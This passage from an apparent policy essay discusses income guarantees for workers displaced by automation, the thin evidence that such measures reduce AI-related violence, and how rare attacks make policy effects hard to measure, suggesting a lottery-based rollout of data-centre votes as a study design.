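Workers usually get help only after they lose their jobs. If fear of losing a job is enough to change votes, as the studies of automation suggest, retraining may come too late to affect their politics. A guarantee made in advance, such as temporary pay for anyone whose job disappears, might reassure more people. It would have to cover job losses from any cause, since workers and officials often will not be able to tell whether AI was responsible. However, money does not restore the status that some people lose with their work.

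There is very little evidence that any of these measures would reduce violence. The decline of machine-breaking in nineteenth-century Britain is a weak precedent, because wages, policing and politics changed at the same time as regulation and welfare. No study has tested whether appeals against automated decisions or votes on data centres prevent attacks. Governments can still justify the measures on other grounds. For example, a wrongful refusal of benefits is worth correcting even if the claimant would never hurt anyone.

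Attacks are also too rare to show quickly whether a policy works. Suppose a country had an average of four AI-related attacks a year and a new policy halved the average to two. Even without the policy, about one year in four would have two attacks or fewer by chance, so a single year with few attacks would be very weak evidence that the policy worked. Threats against local officials are probably much more common and would give researchers more data. If a state introduced binding votes on data centres in some counties before others, in an order chosen by lottery, researchers could compare counties with and without the votes on how many threats councillors received and how many residents thought the process was fair.
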